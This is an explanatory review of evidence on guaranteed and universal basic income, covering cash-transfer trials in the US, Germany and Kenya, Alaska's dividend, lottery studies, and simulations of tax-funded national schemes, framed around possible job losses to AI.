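Poorer Americans are much less healthy than richer ones, and 27% of OpenResearch participants had skipped medical care because of the cost. An earlier trial in Stockton, California, had also raised hopes that cash would improve health. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023) reports that recipients' physical and mental health seemed to improve, though the trial had only 131 recipients and 200 people in the control group.

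Miller and colleagues found no such improvement in physical health. They could rule out an average gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations in how people rated their own health, which would move someone up by less than one place in a group of 100. Blood tests of 1,206 participants also showed no improvement in diabetes risk, cholesterol or inflammation. We can learn little about deaths from the trial, because few people aged 21 to 40 die in any three-year period. Before the trial ended, the researchers asked 41 economists to predict its effects on health, and the average forecast was too optimistic.

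Recipients used more healthcare. The share who visited an emergency department in a year rose by 2.5 percentage points, and dental visits also rose. This could improve their health later, but the extra spending was only about $20 a month. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income Americans, raises spending on care by about seven times as much. Miller and colleagues conclude that programmes aimed directly at health are a better way to narrow the health gap between rich and poor.

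Hospital records from Chelsea, however, showed 27% fewer emergency visits among recipients, and the drop was concentrated among people who had not answered the surveys. OpenResearch enrolled only people who answered surveys reliably, and Landry suggests that such people may differ from those who would benefit most. Nobody has yet tested this elsewhere.

### Children

Baby's First Years tested whether money from birth onwards helps children develop. A lottery gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and 600 others $20. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between the two groups in any of the main outcomes when the children were four, including emotional problems and brain activity. Mothers who got the larger payment were no less stressed, but they spent more money on things like books, toys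 and clothes, and about 11 more minutes a week on learning activities with their children.

The OpenResearch payments were three times as large, and participants' households included more than 4,000 children of all ages. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found that parents spent 12.6% more on items for their children. Parenting quality improved by 0.05 standard deviations, mostly because parents supervised their children more closely. The gains were larger in families below the poverty line. Miller and colleagues found that recipients' children were more often up to date with their vaccinations, but no healthier.

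School records showed no consistent change in attendance, suspensions or the number of children repeating a year. However, recipients reported more stress and behavioural problems in their children than the control group did. Krause and colleagues suggest that recipients noticed more problems because they were watching their children more closely. Suspensions did not rise, which fits this explanation, but school records can't rule out real harm at home.

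Benefits may also take longer to appear. Krause and colleagues cite an American study of babies born around the end of the year. Parents of babies born just before the new year received a larger tax refund in the baby's first year, and those children did better at school and earned more as adults.

### Why did the German gains last?

In the German trial, Bohmann and colleagues combined mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction into one index. Recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the control group during the payments, 0.33 higher six months after they ended and 0.36 higher a year after that. In the American OpenResearch trial, stress fell by almost 0.1 standard deviations in the first year, but by the second year recipients' mental health was no different from the control group's. Miller and colleagues can rule out an average mental health gain of more than 0.028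 standard deviations over the whole trial. The German effect would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about 15 places, and the largest gain that fits the American data would move them up one.

Chance probably doesn't explain this gap, even though the German trial had only 107 recipients. The 95% interval for its effect runs from about 0.23 to 0.53, far above any effect consistent with the American data.

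The possibility of biased answers is harder to dismiss, because the German results come from surveys and recipients knew that a group campaigning for basic income was paying them. The researchers had registered a plan to measure a stress hormone in hair, but too few people sent in usable samples. They had not registered the survey measures they used instead, although they had fixed the questions before the lottery. But at the end of the trial, recipients did not support basic income more than the control group did. They also became less satisfied with their income over time while their other gains held steady, which would be odd if they were trying to make the payments look good.

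Some people in the control group may have felt worse because they missed out on a well-publicised €1,200 a month. Their life satisfaction fell slightly, but their mental health did not, so disappointment could explain only a small part of the results.

#### Pandemic aid and starting income

The pandemic aid that American control groups also received does not seem to have hidden the effect of an extra $1,000 a month. That aid came to $817 billion nationwide in the first two years of the pandemic, according to Equitable Growth (2022), an American research organisation. If it had hidden the effect, the gains should have been smallest at first and grown after the aid ran out, but they were largest at first and then shrank. Equitable Growth's *New research highlights the impact of COVID-era unconditional cash benefits* shows that American poverty fell in 2021 and rose again in 2022, just as the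 gains in the OpenResearch trial were disappearing.

Starting income doesn't explain the gap well either. The American recipients were poorer and gained less, although economists usually expect extra money to do more for poorer people. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Americans spent the money on urgent needs and had none left for changes they cared about. If so, the better-off American recipients should have gained more, but Miller and colleagues found no improvement in mental health over the trial as a whole for participants either above or below the poverty line. These comparisons are rough, and even the better-off group had low incomes.

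#### Size of payment

Bohmann and colleagues consider the amount of money each person controlled more important. The German recipients all lived alone when the trial began, while American recipients usually shared the payment with a family.

| Trial | Monthly payment | Average household size | Payment per person | Effect on mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €1,200 | 1 | €1,200 | Lasting improvement |
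| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 3 | About $330 | Improvement in the first year only |
| Compton | About $500 | 4.4 | About $110 | None found |
| Chelsea | $200 to $400 | 3.2 | At most $200 | None found |

The table supports this explanation, since only the largest payment per person had a lasting effect. Because recipients shared the money, some benefits also went to people whose well-being the researchers did not measure. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that others in OpenResearch recipients' households were more likely to be in education or training. But the American payment was just as large in the second year as in the first, so its size alone cannot explain why the early gains faded.

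#### Healthcare, work and savings

Public healthcare might matter too. Nearly everyone in Germany is insured, but 29% of the American participants had no health insurance at the start, and the payments did not make recipients less worried about medical bills. However, the American recipients spent only about $20 a month of the money on medical costs, which left plenty for other things. Bohmann and colleagues also cite a Canadian cash trial that did not produce a lasting improvement in mental health, despite the country's public health insurance. Its participants were homeless, so the comparison is loose.

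The drop in employment in the American trial was too small to explain why its results differed from the German ones. Work can give people structure and company, and the German recipients kept their jobs, but American employment fell by only about 4 percentage points. To cancel out an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations, each person who stopped working would have had to get worse by about 7 standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

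Savings better explain what happened when the payments stopped. The German recipients still had money saved, and many had settled into new habits. During the trial, they spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and may have slept longer. The American recipients had taken on higher rents and loan repayments, which Miller and colleagues think may have made them anxious as the payments neared their end. This doesn't fully explain why the American gains had disappeared by the second year, when recipients had many months of payments left.

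The larger payment per person and the savings it allowed are probably the main reasons for the difference. The German result is good evidence that a generous payment can improve the lives of single people who already have jobs. It is much weaker evidence about families who have lost their wages, because they would have to live on the payment and could save little of it.

### Why does extra money often leave other outcomes unchanged?

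Landry thinks people expected too much from the American pilots, partly because they assumed that income itself explained the whole link between income and well-being. People with higher incomes are healthier, but they also tend to have better education and safer jobs, which a cash payment does not provide. The Yale Budget Lab, for example, assumes that income itself accounts for only a fifth of the link between family income in childhood and earnings in adulthood.

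Recipients also use the money for different purposes. Suppose one in 20 spends it on a neglected medical problem and their health improves by 0.3 standard deviations, while the others fix a car or move house. Average health would rise by only 0.015 standard deviations, too little for even the OpenResearch trial to detect. A health programme would look far more effective because it spends all its money on health. OpenResearch recipients also worked only 1.3 hours a week less, which is not enough extra time to take a degree or start a business.

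These arguments work well for health and education but less well for food security and stress, which extra money ought to improve for almost anyone who is short of it. Landry admits that the lack of lasting gains in those two areas is puzzling.

### What kind of poverty did the money relieve?

The American payments eased month-to-month shortages of money, so recipients could spend more on food and rent and cope better when their income dipped. The payments did not relieve the lack of wealth, poor health or problems at school that often go with a low income. *Unconditional Cash Study* (OpenResearch, 2024) concludes that cash alone cannot solve chronic illness, a lack of childcare or high housing costs.

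Many advocates reply that having more to spend, and more choice over how to spend it, is the benefit. Landry argues that Congress shouldn't treat support for poor people as an investment that has to pay for itself. Miller and colleagues point out that recipients could buy what they valued most, even if this did not make them healthier. This is a strong reply to anyone who calls the payments a failure because blood tests did not improve. It also implies that most of the benefit ends when the payments do, so advocates cannot credibly present a short programme as a way out of poverty.

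Some advocates make stronger claims. In *Despite Misleading Reporting, Guaranteed Income Programs Help Families*, a brief for the anti-poverty group CLASP, Burnside (2025) says that results have "overwhelmingly demonstrated the success" of the payments in helping people achieve economic well-being. That is fair only if economic well-being means being able to buy more, rather than becoming financially secure.

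#### Cash at moments of change

The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, accepts in *Right on Time* (2026) that average effects on savings and earnings are often small. It argues that cash helps most during transitions, such as having a baby, leaving prison or losing a job, when a small setback can turn into a lasting one. Among young people leaving foster care in New York City, for example, homelessness fell from 13% to 1% within a year of their first payments.

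A pilot in Oakland, California, had a control group, so it offers better evidence than the foster care figure, which is only a before-and-after comparison. When the government withdrew pandemic aid halfway through the pilot, recipients had steadier incomes and worried less about bills than the control group, but the payments did not raise their long-term savings.

The general claim that cash helps at major transitions is harder to assess, because the Economic Security Project looked back over more than 250 pilots and picked out the moments when cash seemed to help. Baby's First Years also began at a major transition but did not improve children's development. The Economic Security Project replies that $333 a month was too little to change such outcomes, and that the extra spending and time for the baby were what mattered. This may be true, but choosing the outcome after seeing the results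 makes it easy to find support for a theory.

Losing a job to AI would be a transition, and it often creates the sudden gap between income and bills that helped make cash useful in Oakland. But the group's strongest examples come from new parents, young people leaving care and former prisoners. They don't show how much a payment would help a laid-off worker with a mortgage, or whether it would still help years later if the worker hadn't found a new job.

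## What happens when the payment is permanent or goes to a whole community?

A national basic income would differ from the pilots in ways that affect work. It would have no end date, recipients' neighbours would get it too, and recipients would help fund it through their taxes. If AI displaced much of the workforce, many recipients would also have no job to return to. UBI experiments are small because they are expensive, according to *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026), so they leave questions about the wider economy unanswered. Researchers have looked for answers in lottery wins, Alaska's oil dividend, and payments to whole towns and villages. None of these led to a mass exit from work, but most of the payments were small, and recipients' taxes funded hardly any of them.

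### Payments that don't stop

A three-year trial probably understates how much people would cut back on work if the payment were permanent. OpenResearch recipients got $34,200 more than the control group over three years. The same payment from age 25 to 65 would come to $456,000, enough to change a career plan. People who know their payments will end also have a good reason to keep a job. Some people may take a degree or a long break while the money lasts, which would make the trial overstate the cutback, but this is unlikely to outweigh such a large difference in lifetime income.

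Lottery winners keep their money for good, so economists use them to study permanent gains. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues compared American households that had won a lottery with households that won later (*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, 2024). Earnings fell by about 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the 28 cents that households gave up in the OpenResearch trial. Better-off households cut their earnings by more, which a trial that enrols only people on low incomes would miss.

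The 52-cent figure depends on how the researchers converted a prize into a yearly income, since winners can spread the money over their lives in many ways. Winners can also use a large prize to pay off a mortgage at once, which they could not do with $1,000 a month.

Swedish lottery winners seem to have reacted less. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) cite a study in which a gain of $140,000 lowered employment by 2 percentage points. They also show how to compare a prize with a lifelong payment by calculating what the future payments are worth today at 3% interest. By that method, $12,000 a year for life is worth about $360,000. If the Swedish response grew in proportion, employment would fall by about 5 points, slightly more than the 4.1 points in the OpenResearch trial.

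Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who receive a lasting share of their casino's profits, did not work less. However, the casino also created jobs, which could have hidden a small fall in work. A permanent payment would probably reduce work by more than the three-year trials suggest. Based on the American lottery results, a reasonable upper guess is twice the reduction seen in those trials.

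### When the neighbours are paid too

If a whole town receives money, people spend some of it in local shops, and the shops may hire. Employers who lose staff may also raise wages, which draws other people into work. A pilot with scattered recipients misses both effects, so it would overstate the fall in employment. But time off is also more enjoyable, and less embarrassing, when friends have it too, and missing this effect would make the pilot understate the fall.

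The Spanish Christmas lottery is a rare case of a windfall that reaches many neighbours at once, because thousands of people can share a winning number. The prize can be worth about 3.5% of a province's yearly output. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023) cites research that found more entrepreneurial activity in winning provinces, partly because people there were spending more.

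#### Alaska's dividend

Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into an investment fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the returns. The dividend was usually between $1,000 and $2,000 per person in the two decades to 2015, and the average household got about $3,900 a year. The payments have no end date, although politicians have since reduced them.

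Everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no control group within the state. Jones and Marinescu built one with the synthetic control method. Using data from 1977 to 1981, before the dividend, they searched for the weighted mix of other states that best matched Alaska's employment rate, industries, ages and education. The best match combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. In those years, the employment rate for people aged 16 and over was 63.9% in both Alaska and the mix. Jones and Marinescu then followed both until 2014, using the mix to estimate what Alaska would have looked like without the dividend. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise with other states and starting years, making 1,836 comparisons.

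After 1982, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than the mix's, and 94% of the chance comparisons produced a larger gap. The share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 points, from about 10%, mainly among married women. Some of the additional part-time workers had probably moved from full-time jobs, and others may have been new to work.

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so this is good evidence against a large fall in employment but not against a small one. Jones and Marinescu calculate from the Swedish lottery results that the dividend should have lowered employment by 1.7 points, which is well within that interval.

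Jones and Marinescu think local spending made up for much of the expected 1.7-point fall in employment. The average dividend in their calculation is $1,495 per person. If people spend half of it, and 69% of that spending goes to local businesses, each person adds about $516 to the local economy. Earlier research on government spending found about 1.9 extra jobs per $100,000, so the dividend would create roughly one job for every 100 people. That 1-point gain would reduce the fall to 0.7 points. The explanation is plausible, but they did not observe the extra spending, and their employment estimate depends heavily on which states they use for comparison. When they used one mix of states to match both the overall employment rate and the part-time rate, the dividend appeared to raise employment by 3.2 points.

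In 2018, the economists Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskan families of different sizes and found that people worked about 1% less for every 10% rise in unearned income. This figure is not comparable with the elasticity of −0.18 in the OpenResearch trial, which relates employment to total income. Their method relies on the fact that a family of five gets five dividends, so a rise in the dividend increases its income by more than a couple's. Their result differs from Jones and Marinescu's but does not necessarily conflict with it. If the dividend creates jobs across Alaska, large and small families benefit alike, so comparing them cancels out that benefit and leaves only the income effect.

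Bibler and colleagues doubt both studies. They argue that family size is a poor basis for comparison because it is probably related to work for reasons other than the dividend. They point out that workers completed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline five years before the first dividend and that the state repealed its income tax in 1980, so the dividend was not the only change in Alaska's labour market. Jones and Marinescu had checked the tax repeal and found no effect on employment, but their check is weak because they had only two years of data from before the dividend began.

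To avoid these problems, Bibler and colleagues looked at how work changed in the months after each payment between 1994 and 2017, and whether the change depended on the size of the dividend. For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked 1.25 fewer hours a week in those months, while men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job. The women seem to have worked less because they had more income, while the men seem to have benefited from extra hiring as people spent the money. Over a full year, the total amount of work fell by 0.8%.

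If that response grew in proportion, a payment of $12,000 would reduce work by nearly 10%. This is a rough guide at best, since people may treat a yearly cheque differently from a monthly income. The average dividend was an eighth of $12,000, so we can't learn from Alaska whether people would leave work if they could live on the payment.

#### A Canadian town

In the mid-1970s, the Canadian province of Manitoba tested a more generous payment called Mincome, a negative income tax. The payment shrank by about 50 cents for each dollar a household earned. Every household in and around the town of Dauphin could receive it if its income was low enough. In Winnipeg, Mincome paid only selected households, scattered among neighbours who got nothing.

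In *Basic Income in a Small Town* (2017), the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner used this difference to study Dauphin, where the share of people in the labour market fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed nearly 30% of that fall to living in a place where everyone was eligible, based on a comparison with the smaller fall in Winnipeg. Making everyone eligible therefore seems to have increased the fall in work in Dauphin, whereas Jones and Marinescu think it reduced the fall in Alaska.

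One possible reason is that some people could live on Dauphin's payments, so taking time off could become common. But the payments lasted only about three years, and part of the fall came from the substitution effect. Dauphin is also a single small town, so any local change in those years could have affected the result. The result is a reason to take social effects seriously, but it doesn't reliably measure their size.

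#### Villages in Kenya

The largest trial of a universal payment is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 195 villages in 2018. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report the early results in *Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. The team randomly assigned whole villages to one of four groups, so the results include the effects neighbours have on one another.

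| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | About $22.50 a month for 12 years |
| Short-term | 80 | About $22.50 a month for 2 years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
| Control | 100 | None |

The monthly payment covers basic needs such as staple food. When researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, all three paid groups had received about the same amount. The long-term and short-term groups had also received it in the same way, and differed only in how long they expected the payments to continue.

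People in the long-term villages did not work less overall, but the kind of work they did changed. Their hours of wage work fell, entirely in farming, and they spent slightly more hours running their own businesses, mostly small shops. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their net revenue nearly doubled. Wages also rose, and people from outside the villages seem to have filled the farm jobs that recipients left. The researchers found no clear change in consumer prices, but could not measure them precisely. A whole country would have fewer outsiders to hire, so employers might find it harder to replace workers.

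The short-term group made a similar shift from wage work to self-employment, and its total hours did not fall either. It started fewer businesses than the long-term group, although that difference could be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that because opening a shop takes a large sum upfront, people have more reason to save for one if they expect years of further income. Long-term recipients did put much more money into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the whole pot. If this explanation is right, short pilots in poor countries miss some of the businesses that people would start with a permanent payment.

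The lump sum did at least as well as the promise of 12 years of payments on most business outcomes, and it raised household income by about half. The rise in income among long-term recipients was not statistically significant. The new businesses are therefore a good reason to give people capital, but not to make the payment permanent.

*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (2020), by the same researchers, found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when COVID-19 arrived during the lean farming season. They were still less hungry and less depressed than the control group. The trial is still running, and GiveDirectly's *Sending monthly payments to people living in extreme poverty in Africa* reports only the early findings.

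GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that recipients in a different programme in Kenya were spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years after they were paid. They had received a one-off grant of about $1,000 per household, so this result cannot show how people respond to 12 years of basic income.

Cash payments typically don't reduce work in poorer countries. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, describes a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that people on average worked more when they received money. But the response depends on who receives the money. *The unintended effects of universalizing social pensions* (2026) reports that when Mexico extended its pension to all older people,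 employment fell significantly only among the poorest quarter of them. For this group, some of the extra income therefore replaced lost wages.

The Kenyan results don't reliably predict how much people in rich countries would work. Many Kenyan villagers could have started businesses that their neighbours would have used, but they lacked the money. An office worker who loses a job to AI usually needs a new employer rather than money to start a business, and $1,000 a month did not make OpenResearch participants significantly more likely to start one.

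### When recipients pay for it themselves

An oil fund paid for Alaska's dividend, and donors paid for the Kenyan trial and most of the American pilots. A national government would have to raise taxes, which would make working less rewarding. A national program would therefore probably reduce work more than these programs did.

Local shops also gain more from outside money than they would from a tax-funded UBI. A donor who sends $1,000 to a village gives people there $1,000 more to spend, but a government that taxes some residents to pay others raises spending only if the recipients spend more of the money than the taxpayers would have. Jones and Marinescu think extra hiring protected jobs in Alaska, but a UBI funded by national taxes would probably lead to less of it.

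Bibler and colleagues consider the lack of a tax in Alaska a strength because it lets them measure the effect of the payment alone. They also reason that governments could fund a UBI with many different taxes. That is reasonable for research, but a finance ministry needs to know the combined effect of the payment and the tax that funds it. Jones and Marinescu add that even an oil dividend has a cost, since the state could have spent the money on something else.

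Iran came closer to making people pay for their own basic income. In December 2010, the government sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying almost everyone monthly compensation. At first, the payment was worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. In *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), the economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that people worked less, and some signs that women and self-employed men worked more.

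Relative to income, this payment was much larger than Alaska's, so it provides some of the best evidence that a national scheme need not make many people stop working. However, higher prices offset part of the payment, which would have weakened its tendency to make people work less, and inflation soon eroded the rest. More expensive fuel also reduces what an hour's wage will buy, but people may notice this less than a tax on their pay. Nearly the whole country received the payment, so the researchers also had few households without it for comparison.

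The newest national scheme uses no local taxes. On 26 November 2025, the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country, sent every citizen a first quarterly payment of $201.92 (Johnson, *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*). RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* puts the cost at about $30 million a year, which comes from a trust fund. The United States provided the fund's capital. No country has yet funded a large universal payment from income tax, so economists have had to simulate one.

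### When there is no job to leave

People in pilots can usually find another job if they want one. After mass displacement by AI, people might not be able to, and pilot results would then greatly overstate the damage done by people who choose to stop working.

In a town with 100 workers and 100 jobs, if a basic income leads five people to quit, five jobs stay empty and the town loses 5% of its work. But if AI has left only 60 jobs for the same 100 workers, five of the unemployed can replace the five who quit, so the basic income helps to share out the remaining jobs. Sixty people still have jobs, and the town's output and the government's revenue from taxes on wages stay about the same.

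No study has followed a population that lives on a basic income because there is no work for it. The Finnish trial paid unemployed people, but employers were still hiring other Finns, and the payment only replaced a benefit the participants already had. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Marshall Islands have few formal jobs. But the country's payment of about $800 a year is far too little to live on when a boiled egg can sell for a dollar, as RNZ found.

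Even if AI eventually removes most jobs, a fall in the number of people willing to work would matter during the transition. The town example assumes that an unemployed person can fill any vacancy. A laid-off accountant would need years of training to replace a nurse who quits, so hospitals could be short of staff while accountants were out of work. Governments would also still depend on wage taxes to fund the payment. If forecasts of mass displacement turned out to be wrong, people who had been out of work for years might find it hard to return.

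The timing of a full basic income therefore matters. If the United States had introduced one in November 2026, when unemployment was 4%, employers would have struggled to replace many of the people who left their jobs, and the government would have lost tax revenue straight away. The benefit of sharing out scarce jobs would have come only later, if jobs became scarce at all.

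## What do simulations of a tax-funded national basic income show?

The United States has about 267 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion. That is almost half of what the federal government spent in 2024 and 11% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Simulations suggest that replacing existing benefits with a flat payment that costs the same in total would leave many poor households worse off. A payment large enough to avoid this would require much higher taxes, and the harm from those taxes depends heavily on what the government taxes.

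Cutting other programmes would cover only a small part of the cost. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, put the cost of the same payment at $3 trillion in 2017, and estimated that federal tax revenue would have to nearly double to fund it without cuts. A flat $12,000 could not easily replace Medicaid, Social Security (the public pension) or Medicare (public health insurance for older people). Cutting the other main benefits, such as food aid and tax credits for working families, would cover about a fifth of the cost, leaving about $2.4 trillion a year to be raised.

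The $12,000 payment has become cheaper relative to federal spending since 2017, partly because it buys less. In 2017 it came within $800 of the official poverty line for an adult living alone. By 2024 the line was $15,940, and the payment fell about a quarter short of it.

### Gross and net cost

In a hypothetical country of two households, a single woman earns $16,000 and a couple earn $104,000 between them. The government pays each of the three adults $12,000 and funds this with a 30% tax on earnings.

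| Household | Earnings | Payment | New tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single woman | $16,000 | $12,000 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| Couple | $104,000 | $24,000 | $31,200 | −$7,200 |
| Total | $120,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $0 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but most of that money goes back to the household it came from. The net cost is $7,200, a fifth of the gross cost, because only that much moves from the couple to the single woman.

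The gap between gross and net cost can be just as wide in a real country. Paying every American adult $16,000 and every child $8,000, roughly the poverty line, would cost $4.86 trillion gross. If each household paid a new 50% tax on its income until it had paid back the whole payment, the net cost would be about $784 billion on 2024 incomes, or 2.7% of GDP.

That figure is a better measure of the policy's cost than the gross cost, but it makes the policy look easier than it would be. The calculation applies the 50% tax to all income, including existing benefits, so a retiree living on $16,000 of Social Security would gain $8,000 rather than $16,000. The new tax is also added to existing taxes, so a worker who already pays 7.65% in payroll tax and 12% in income tax would keep about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Halving the new tax to 25% would ease this, but a single adult would keep part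 of the payment up to an income of $64,000 instead of $32,000, and the net cost would be much higher. The government would still have to raise that net cost from better-off people through a further tax.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

Researchers simulate a tax-funded national basic income using static microsimulation. They take a survey of thousands of real households and work out each one's taxes and benefits under the current rules. They then change the rules, recalculate, and adjust the size of the payment until the government's budget balances. Finally, they compare each household's income before and after, giving some households more weight so that the sample represents the whole country. "Static" means that everyone in the simulation keeps the same job and hours.

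Browne and Immervoll (2018), in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*, simulated a basic income in Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Both worked at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which presents the same results in a short policy brief (OECD 2017). Everyone below pension age receives a flat payment, with a separate rate for children. It replaces unemployment benefits, family benefits, student grants, early retirement pensions and the means-tested minimum income that most countries pay as a last resort. Housing benefits stay, and disabled people keep any higher amount they already receive. The government also taxes the payment and abolishes the tax-free allowance, the income on which people pay no tax.

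| Country | Monthly payment per adult, after tax | Payment as a share of the poverty line | Poverty rate before | Poverty rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | 49% | 7% | 8% |
| France | €456 | 50% | 6% | 9% |
| Italy | €158 | 21% | 13% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | 33% | 10% | 15% |

The poverty line here is half the median income, and the rates are calculated from rounded figures. Poverty rises most in Britain because British benefits are tightly targeted at people with low incomes, so spreading the money over everyone leaves less for the poor. Much of Italy's benefit spending goes to people who are not poor, so spreading it over everyone takes less from the poor. Italy's poverty rate stays the same, but about 4% of people escape poverty and another 4% fall into it.

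In all four countries, most people's incomes change noticeably. Early retirees often lose, because a flat payment is much smaller than their pension. Lone parents on low incomes tend to lose the extra help they get for raising children alone. Couples without children often gain, because two flat payments are worth more than the minimum income for a couple. Many middle-income households that currently qualify for no benefits gain too. Some of the poorest British households also gain, because they do not currently claim benefits they are entitled to.

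Even these modest payments need a lot of extra tax. Income tax rates stay the same, but removing the tax-free allowance and taxing the basic income raise tax revenue by about 10% of GDP in Finland and 6% in Britain. Keeping the British payment at the level of the existing minimum income would require raising every income tax rate by a quarter.

The extra tax also changes how much people gain from taking a job. Recipients in the Finnish trial gained much more from taking a job that paid €2,000 a month, because they kept their basic income and paid no extra tax to fund it. When Browne and Immervoll included the tax changes in their simulation, a single Finn without children who took a job at two thirds of the average wage lost the same share of those earnings as under the existing system. In a couple with two children, the first person to take such a job lost 26 percentage points less of their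 pay, but the second lost 17 points more. Under a tax-funded national scheme, single people would therefore lose most of the work incentive that Finland tested, and many second earners would gain less from working than they do now.

The OECD results are good evidence that a basic income could not pay for itself by replacing the welfare state. They are weaker evidence against a larger payment funded by taxes on the rich, which Browne and Immervoll did not simulate. They accept that a larger payment with further tax increases could avoid some of the losses. The simulations use tax and benefit rules from 2015, so the exact amounts are out of date.

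#### Replacing benefits in the United States

American benefits are even more unevenly spread. Hoynes and Rothstein used a 2017 survey to calculate how much cash and food aid different households received in a year, adjusted for household size. Households with someone aged 62 or over received an average of $12,600 per person, those with a disabled member $8,000, families with children $2,200, and everyone else $500. Sharing the same money equally would shift it from older and disabled people to working-age adults, mainly those without children.

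Replacing Social Security and public health insurance with a basic income of $12,000 per adult would cut the average older person's support by more than a third, even if older people could buy insurance at a fair price. The average household with someone over 65 receives $17,400 a year in Social Security, plus public health insurance worth $12,900.

Laid-off workers with no children or disability now get almost nothing once their unemployment insurance runs out, so they would gain if a basic income replaced existing benefits. Funding a basic income for people displaced by AI this way would transfer money to these workers, much of it from disabled people and pensioners.

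### When people change what they do

In dynamic general-equilibrium models, people can change how much they work, save and study, and wages, interest rates and taxes adjust in response. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, simulated a population resembling Americans in about 2000. People in the model live for up to 80 years and decide whether to go to college, how much to work and save, how much to spend on their children's skills, and how much money to give those children when they grow up. Their wages fluctuate unpredictably, and they can borrow only a limited amount to get through periods of low wages.

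The two economists chose the model's settings to match American data on hours worked, college attendance and inequality. They then compared the model with evidence they had not used to build it. For each $100 of a lottery prize, people in the model cut their yearly earnings by about $2. Real winners cut theirs by $2.34 in the United States and $1.31 in Sweden.

Next, Daruich and Fernández gave every simulated adult the equivalent of $12,000 a year in 2020 prices and raised the tax on wages to pay for it. People then worked less, which lowered tax revenue, so the tax had to rise again and people responded again. The computer repeated these steps until the budget balanced and nobody wanted to change their plans.

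The payment costs 18% of GDP at the start. The tax on an extra dollar of wages rises by an average of 29 cents straight away and 35 cents in the long run. By then people work 21% fewer hours, and the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, is 27% smaller. GDP is 20% lower, so the same payment takes up 28% of it. But after-tax income inequality falls by about half.

To weigh these changes, the researchers calculated what share of their own consumption people would give up to avoid the policy. Adults alive when it begins would give up 6% on average, though about a quarter of them would favour the policy. People born long afterwards would give up 22%. Adults in the bottom quarter for cognitive skills gain slightly, while those in the top quarter lose the equivalent of 13% of their consumption.

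#### Why later generations lose more

Adults alive when the basic income starts already have their education and any money their parents gave them. Parents of people born later invest 11.5% less in their children's skills, partly because a higher tax takes more of what a skilled child will earn, and give them 32% less money when they grow up. Daruich told Stanford Social Innovation Review that people also need less emergency savings when they can always count on a payment. With less saving, firms have less capital, and wages fall.

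In the later version of the paper, a basic income makes adults of all ages worse off on average, and they gain only under different assumptions about taxes or capital. An early draft found that older adults gained, and the idea that a basic income helps people alive today at the expense of their descendants comes partly from that draft.

One of the model's experiments helps explain why donor-funded pilots can go well even if a tax-funded national policy would not. Daruich and Fernández simulated giving the payment to a single generation for life without taxing anyone to fund it, much as a donor would. That generation worked 10% fewer hours, about twice the reduction in the OpenResearch trial, but it invested more in its children and was far better off. When the same generation had to fund its own payment through taxes, it worked 17% fewer hours, invested less in its children and ended up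 worse off than with no payment at all.

### Why the models disagree

The table gives the results of several versions of Daruich and Fernández's model. A negative number is the share of their consumption that people would give up to avoid the policy.

| Version of the model | Adults alive at the start | People born much later |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | −6% | −22% |
| Tax on wages, children's skills unaffected | −6% | −13% |
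| Tax on wages, capital and interest rates unaffected | +2% | −4% |
| Tax on wages, skills, capital and interest rates all unaffected | +3% | −1% |
| Tax on wages, payment replaces an existing flat transfer | −3% | −12% |
| Tax on purchases | +2% | +7% |

If capital does not shrink, most of the harm disappears. This version fits a small country that can borrow abroad better than it fits the United States, where foreign money could not easily replace a large drop in saving. For later generations, the assumption about children's skills matters about half as much as the one about capital. It is also one of the less certain parts of the model, because the evidence that money improves children's skills is mixed, and the Baby's First Years trial found no gain. If parents' spending affects skills less than the model assumes, the loss for later generations would be closer to 13% than 22%.

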